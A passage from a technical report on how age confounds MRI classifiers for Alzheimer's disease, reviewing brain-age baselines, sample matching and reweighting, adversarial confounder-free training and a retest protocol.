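Hippocampal volume alone did no better than chance in NACC, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. Measurements from the whole brain reached about 78% there and 75% in ADNI. This is evidence that MRI can help distinguish confirmed Alzheimer's from other diseases, not just from healthy brains. But the scan added very little to what doctors already knew. In NACC, it helped the model find one more Alzheimer's patient and avoid one false positive. In ADNI, it helped the model avoid two false positives but find no additional Alzheimer's patients.

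The paper stresses the improvement over doctors, who had correctly diagnosed 15 of the 29 NACC patients and 30 of the 87 in ADNI. The comparison favours the models because the doctors' figures are for their first diagnosis, whereas the researchers used each person's latest suitable scan, which may be years later. The models also chose between only two answers. The paper doesn't report how often the doctors wrongly diagnosed Alzheimer's in the comparison group.

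The researchers selected the atypical patients for good story recall but set no such limit for the comparison group, so good recall is itself a sign of Alzheimer's in this sample. In ADNI, the comparison group had smaller hippocampi, so a larger hippocampus counted towards Alzheimer's. That explains how hippocampal volume could do fairly well there, but the same rule would fail on typical patients. Some of the atypical patients may have had typical Alzheimer's at an early stage, when patients can still pass a memory cut-off.

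The anatomical differences were not consistent between datasets either. In NACC, the atypical patients had more atrophy than the comparison group in many frontal and parietal areas, while in ADNI the comparison group had more atrophy in nearly every area that differed. The researchers did not report training on one dataset and testing on the other. They plot participants' ages but give no averages, so it is unclear how well age alone would have predicted the label.

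### The brain-age gap as a comparator

Even a classifier that passes some of these tests may be measuring little more than how old a brain looks. Researchers can check this with the brain-age gap. They train a model to estimate age from healthy people's scans, apply it to everyone and calculate:

brain-age gap = predicted age − actual age

A positive gap means that the brain looks older than it is. Dukart and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the gap in mild Alzheimer's was about ten years.

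The raw gap between predicted and actual age needs correcting, because these models' estimates tend to skew towards the average age. If a model predicts 82 for healthy 85-year-olds and 68 for healthy 65-year-olds, the older group gets a gap of −3 and the younger group +3, though neither is ageing unusually. Researchers usually fit this trend in healthy people and subtract it.

The corrected brain-age gap is a hard baseline to beat. In *SPARE-Tau*, a brain-age model had an average error of 4.22 years in 352 healthy people, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.3 years. If patients' gaps averaged ten years and had the same standard deviation, the gap would separate patients from controls with an AUC of about 0.91. If the patients' standard deviation were 8 years, the AUC would still be about 0.85. These estimates combine figures from different samples, but they suggest that a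 model trained without any Alzheimer's patients could match many trained classifiers. A disease classifier should do clearly better than the gap on the same people.

*Association of Lacunes with Risk Factors, Cognition, and Atrophy* describes SPARE-AD as a score for atrophy in the hippocampus and the temporal and parietal lobes, and its companion SPARE-BA as a score for general brain ageing.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether a disease classifier outperforms the brain-age gap. Garcia Condado, Verdugo Recuero and colleagues (2025), in *Aging as an active player in Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained brain-age models on different sets of brain measurements and cognitive scores. The models that estimated age best produced gaps that were less useful for classifying Alzheimer's, and the models tuned for classification were worse at estimating age, so the features that best predict age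 are not the ones that best predict the diagnosis. But logistic regressions trained directly on the diagnosis were not consistently more accurate than the gaps. The study also defined its groups clinically, which favours any model that uses cognitive scores.

A comparison with other dementias would be more informative. Several of these diseases also shrink the brain and make it look old, so the brain-age gap should help little in telling them from Alzheimer's, but a classifier that detects Alzheimer's should still succeed. Researchers could fit one model with age, sex and the brain-age gap and a second that also includes the classifier's score, then compare the two on biomarker-confirmed patients. If the score adds nothing, the comparison gives no evidence that the classifier detects more than an old-looking brain.

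## Train the classifier to rely less on age, then test it again

When a deep network fails these checks, subtracting an age slope from its inputs may not be enough. Subtraction suits measurements that exist before training, such as hippocampal volume, but a deep network derives its own measurements from the image. In *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify sex from 10,686 scans in a study of adolescent development. The confounder was puberty, which was further advanced in the girls. They subtracted its linear effect from every voxel before training, but the network's internal features were still about as closely related to puberty as those of an ordinary network. The alternatives are to change the training sample, give the network the person's age, or penalise features that predict age.

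### Restrict, match or reweight the sample

The right choice depends on where the classifier will be used. Rao and colleagues call a variable a confound only if its link with the label differs between the sample and the population the model is meant for. If patients are much older than controls in the training data but not in the memory clinic that will use the classifier, the training sample needs correcting.

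The table shows an invented cohort of 200 controls and 200 patients in which age alone has an AUC of about 0.83.

| Age | Controls | Patients | Kept in each group after matching | Weight of each control | Weight of each patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60s | 120 | 20 | 20 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| 70s | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 80s | 20 | 120 | 20 | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 100 | | |

Restricting the age range is the simplest option. Keeping only people in their 70s would balance this cohort but leave 120 of the 400 people, and the results would apply only to that age group. Restriction is best when one group has nobody of a certain age, as in OASIS-1, where only the controls include people under 60. The cut-off is often a compromise. Leming and colleagues set theirs at 55 because a higher one would have left too few scans.

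Matching keeps equal numbers of patients and controls in each decade of age, which here discards half of both groups. It discards less of the smaller group when the other group is much larger. Tinauer and colleagues began with 1,042 patient scans and 2,227 control scans and kept 990 of each, losing only 5% of the patient scans but more than half of the control scans.

Matching can also leave a sample that no longer resembles the patients. In the invented cohort, matching reduces the share of patients in their 80s from 60% to 20% and the patients' average age from about 80 to 75. The network would learn what Alzheimer's looks like in the oldest patients from 20 people.

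Reweighting keeps everyone but makes some people count more in the training loss. To make age and diagnosis independent while keeping the overall mix of ages, the weight is:

weight = (share of people that age × share with that diagnosis) / share with both

For a patient in their 60s, this weight is (0.35 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 3.5. Reweighting reduces precision in a way that is easy to miss. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 116 in each group, only slightly more than the 100 that matching keeps. The 20 youngest patients account for 35% of the total weight in the patient group, and a large network could memorise their scans. Reweighting works best when every age group has a reasonable number of people and no weight is very large.

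### Add synthetic scans for missing ages

Matching and reweighting can't add groups that are missing from the sample. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues described earlier, the training data had no younger controls or older patients. Repeating the scans that were hardest for the network to classify barely helped, because none came from the missing groups. Adding synthetic scans helped more. These were made by altering younger patients' scans to look older and older controls' scans to look younger.

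They also tried synthetic ageing on training data that covered all ages, choosing the target ages at which the classifier made the largest errors. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.4% for controls in their 80s and fell only from 97.1% to 95.7% for patients of that age. A good correction should produce this pattern, but the figures for controls come from slices of only about 28 scans.

In the biased experiment, Xia and colleagues withheld younger controls and older patients from the classifier, but they had trained the image generators on the full training set, which included those people. A team whose cohort lacked them would face a harder problem, because it would have to train the generators on other data. The method also assumes that the generators can add 15 years of ageing to a scan without changing the signs of disease.

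### Give the network the person's age

A deep network that takes age as an input can correct for normal brain shrinkage with age. But if patients are older than controls in the training data, it can also treat age as a sign of disease, as a simpler classifier can. Matching or reweighting the training data by age first removes most of this problem, so it works better to combine this step with adding age. Without it, adding age is suitable only if the classifier is meant for people whose age and diagnosis are linked in the same way as in the sample.

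Adding age can improve a classifier for reasons other than confounding. *Parcel2Progression*, the August 2026 classifier that uses a series of scans, reached a balanced accuracy of 89.2% with the person's age at each visit and 86.5% without it. With relative ages, which presumably give the time between visits but not how old the person is, it reached 89.0%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from information about how quickly the brain changed, but the evidence is weak because the differences are no larger than the variation between test folds.

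*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) describes a simpler model that estimates separate maps of how age and Alzheimer's change grey matter, then finds the diagnosis that best explains a scan given the person's age. It was 88.1% accurate, and its disease map highlighted the hippocampus.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training penalises a network for storing information about age. It divides the model into a feature extractor, which turns the scan into a list of numbers, a diagnosis head, which predicts the disease from them, and an age predictor, which estimates age from the same numbers. Each round has three steps:

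1. Update the extractor and the diagnosis head to improve the diagnosis.
2. Hold the extractor fixed and train the age predictor to estimate age as well as it can.
3. Hold the age predictor fixed and change the extractor so that the age estimates get worse.

The approach comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, adapted it to confounders in medical images. Their extractor minimises:

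diagnosis loss + λ × r²(age, predicted age)

The age predictor is trained to maximize r², and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 1.

They trained the age predictor only on controls, because in a mixed group a sign of disease can also predict age. In the invented cohort above, a perfect disease marker, equal to 1 in every patient and 0 in every control, would have a correlation with age of about 0.6. If the age predictor were trained on everyone, the penalty for this marker would be about 0.36, and training would push the network to discard it. Among controls the marker is always 0, so it can't predict age and isn't penalised, while signs of normal ageing still are.

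### What the confounder-free network achieved

Zhao and colleagues' main test used brain scans of 122 people with HIV (average age 51) and 223 controls (average age 45). They scored the networks on everyone and on an age-matched subset of 122 people from each group. The specificities below are calculated from the published balanced accuracies and sensitivities.

| | Ordinary network | Confounder-free network |
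|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, age-matched | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Sensitivity, younger half | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Sensitivity, older half | 65.7% | 76.4% |
| Specificity, younger half | 83% | 75% |
| Specificity, older half | 85% | 88% |

The ordinary network lost about three points when it could no longer use age, while the confounder-free network lost none. The confounder-free network also detected far more of the younger patients. The gap in sensitivity between the halves shrank from 29 points to 14, but the gap in specificity grew from 2 points to 13. The new gap could be chance, since each half had only about 60 controls, but researchers still need to check both kinds of error after a correction.

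Zhao and colleagues then trained a new age predictor on each network's final features. In held-out controls, predicted and actual age had a correlation of 0.95 for the ordinary network and 0.12 for the confounder-free one.

A second experiment, on sex differences in adolescent brains with puberty again as the confounder, supports training the confounder predictor on one group. On a test set balanced for puberty, balanced accuracy was 87.3% with no correction, 88.5% when the predictor was trained on boys only, and 83.3% when it was trained on everyone. Training it on girls only gave 84.3%, probably because few girls were at an early stage of puberty. By the same reasoning, an Alzheimer's classifier needs controls across the whole age range of its patients. Zhao and colleagues warn that if everyone in one group is older than everyone in the other, no method that uses the data alone can be guaranteed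 to remove the bias.

None of these experiments involved Alzheimer's. Shah and colleagues tested a related method on ADNI, with age and sex as confounders. Their network contains a layer that models each internal feature as

feature = b₁ × age + b₂ × sex + b₃ × diagnosis + remainder

and subtracts only the age and sex terms. Including diagnosis in the equation keeps the effect of disease from being attributed to age. They measured how closely the features still depended on the confounders with squared distance correlation, which is zero if there is no dependence of any shape. It fell from 0.20 to 0.05 in controls and from 0.25 to 0.09 in Alzheimer's patients.

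The ordinary network was slightly more accurate than the corrected one. Shah and colleagues attribute this to "cheating" with the confounders, and they may be right, but the correction would also lower accuracy if it removed real signs of disease. A test set in which age doesn't predict the diagnosis would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Parcel2Progression: residualisation overshoots

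*Parcel2Progression* includes a confounder analysis on ADNI. The researchers used linear probes to predict the diagnosis and several confounders from the network's frozen features for single scans. They then used a regression fitted to the training data to subtract the effects of age, sex, site, field strength and scanner manufacturer from the features, and ran the probes again.

| Predicted from the features | Before | After |
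|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Age (correlation) | 0.63 | −0.52 |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Manufacturer (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Field strength (AUC) | 0.99 | 0.28 |

An AUC of 0.14 is as informative as one of 0.86, because reversing the ranking turns one into the other. The lower figures therefore don't support the paper's interpretation that the features no longer reliably identify the confounders. If the regression had removed the confounders' effects, the AUC would have been near 0.5 and the correlation near zero. The regression probably fitted the training scans too closely and subtracted too much from new ones. Because it uses each test person's own age and sex, it can add that information back into the features with the opposite sign, which is another form of confound leakage.

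Still, the diagnostic AUC stayed steady after a large change to the age-related part of the features, so a linear classifier doesn't seem to depend on that part. The classifier also had little to gain from the confounders in this sample, because the confounders alone predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of only 0.58.

The subtraction was a test of frozen features and didn't change the final classifier, whose performance still varied with age:

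| Age | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or under | 73% | 0.87 |
| 66–75 | 85% | 0.95 |
| 76–85 | 84% | 0.90 |
| Over 85 | 82% | 0.86 |

The youngest and oldest groups have almost the same AUC, but balanced accuracy is nine points lower in the youngest. The threshold may be wrong for younger people, in which case an age-specific threshold would be an easier fix than retraining. The youngest group's accuracy varied widely between folds, so its true value is uncertain. The analysis doesn't include a test in which the link between age and diagnosis is removed or reversed.

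### Separating disease from covariates

*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) describes MedIDL, a network designed to store information about age separately instead of deleting it. One part of the network learns features that predict the disease, another learns age, sex and site, and a third captures other differences between individuals. A decoder must rebuild the input from all three parts, which discourages the network from discarding information.

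The covariate part learns age by comparing pairs of people. The target similarity is:

similarity = 1 − |age₁ − age₂| / age range

If ages run from 60 to 90, a 70-year-old and an 85-year-old have a target similarity of 0.5. Training brings the similarity of their covariate features close to 0.5, without requiring the features to change linearly with age.

On ADNI, the network distinguished 201 people with MCI from 238 controls with 85.7% accuracy and an AUC of 0.865. The best competing method was 84.5% accurate, so it classified about five fewer people correctly. The MCI group was older (76.5 years against 73.7), so classifying people by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.60.

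Zhang and colleagues report that each covariate was strongly related only to its own features. They measured this by checking whether people with similar features also had similar ages. This check could miss age information confined to one direction among the 64 disease features, which a trained probe might detect. The training loss also doesn't explicitly penalise age information in the disease features. The study reports no results by age band, on an age-matched test set or in an outside cohort, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the network relies less on age.

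Better performance in other cohorts doesn't prove there is less confounding either. Lteif, Sreerama and colleagues, in *Disease-driven domain generalization for neuroimaging-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, trained a network on US data to recognise normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's. They averaged its heatmaps for each diagnosis, then trained a second network to focus on the same regions. Mean accuracy in three outside cohorts rose from 52.3% to 55.1%, mostly because of AIBL, where it rose from 66.1% to 73.4%. Labelling everyone in AIBL as normal would give 72.6%. They didn't test for age. In the training cohort, Alzheimer's patients were about five years older than controls, so if the first network used signs of ageing, its heatmaps would direct the second network to those signs.

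### Removing too much or too little

A network trained to rely less on age can also lose real signs of disease, because ageing and Alzheimer's affect the same structures. In the averages from Thompson and colleagues near the start of this report, Alzheimer's reduces the hippocampus by about 20.5% and white matter by about 4.5%, while ten years of ageing reduce them by 7% and 4%. Subtracting 1.75 times the white-matter loss from the hippocampal loss cancels the effect of ageing exactly (7 − 1.75 × 4 = 0), but it also shrinks the disease effect from 20.5 to about 12.6. The network then has a smaller disease effect to detect, and the white-matter measurement adds its own noise.

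As with linear age adjustment, silent disease among older controls worsens the loss of disease signal, because the extractor also learns to discard signs of their early atrophy. Training the age predictor only on controls with negative biomarker tests would reduce this risk, but those controls must still cover the patients' age range.

The opposite failure is an age predictor that is too weak. The extractor is trained only to make the current predictor fail, so the features may still contain age information that this predictor can't detect. Researchers should freeze the finished features and train new predictors on them, including larger networks and other types of model. Zhao and colleagues retrained their predictor from scratch but kept the same two-layer design, so another model might find a stronger correlation than their 0.12.

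A successful correction can lower the reported accuracy. The invented classifier in the reversed-link example scored 84% when the test data had the same link between age and diagnosis as the training data, and 75% when the data were balanced. A corrected version that was right for 80% of people in every group would score 80% on both. That is four points lower on the first test set and five points higher on the balanced one, where age doesn't help. The balanced result is the better measure of how well a classifier detects disease.

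### The retest

Researchers should choose the correction and its settings, such as λ, on validation data and keep the final test set untouched. Otherwise they may select the version that happens to pass the checks on those particular people. The old and new classifiers should then face the same tests:

| Check | Data | What counts as improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Age-only baseline, including age squared | New training sample, with any weights | AUC close to 0.5 |
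| Sensitivity and specificity by age band | Original test set | Smaller gaps, without losses in the bands that did well |
| AUC with age balanced | Test set in which age doesn't predict the diagnosis | Higher than before |
| Reversed link | Mostly younger patients and older controls, or the opposite of the training data | A smaller drop from the balanced result |
| Partial confounder test | Original test set | Scores share less variation with age within each diagnosis |
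| Confirmed disease | Biomarker-confirmed patients and people with other dementias | No loss of sensitivity and no more false positives |

The results on the balanced test and in the confirmed patients matter most. If a correction improves performance on the balanced test without lowering sensitivity in the confirmed patients, the classifier probably relies less on age while still using the signs of disease. A new age probe is also worth running, but a lower score on it is only supporting evidence. Researchers should also repeat the site and scanner checks, since matching on age can change the mix of hospitals.

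Matching shrinks the training set, so in the invented cohort, researchers should also compare the network trained on 200 matched people with one trained on 200 people drawn at random from the original 400. They should train both several times from different random starting points, so that they don't mistake a lucky run for an effect of matching.

Small changes in accuracy need a paired test, which counts only the people whose result changed. Suppose the new classifier corrects 14 of the old one's errors and makes 5 new ones. If both were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence of improvement is suggestive at best. If the 14 are mostly older controls and the 5 mostly older patients, retraining may only have lowered older people's scores, and a different threshold could have had the same effect without retraining.

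If several corrections fail on the balanced test set, the cohort may have too few younger patients or older controls for the network to learn from. Zhao and colleagues still consider recruiting enough people of matching ages a fundamental way to separate a disease from its confounders.
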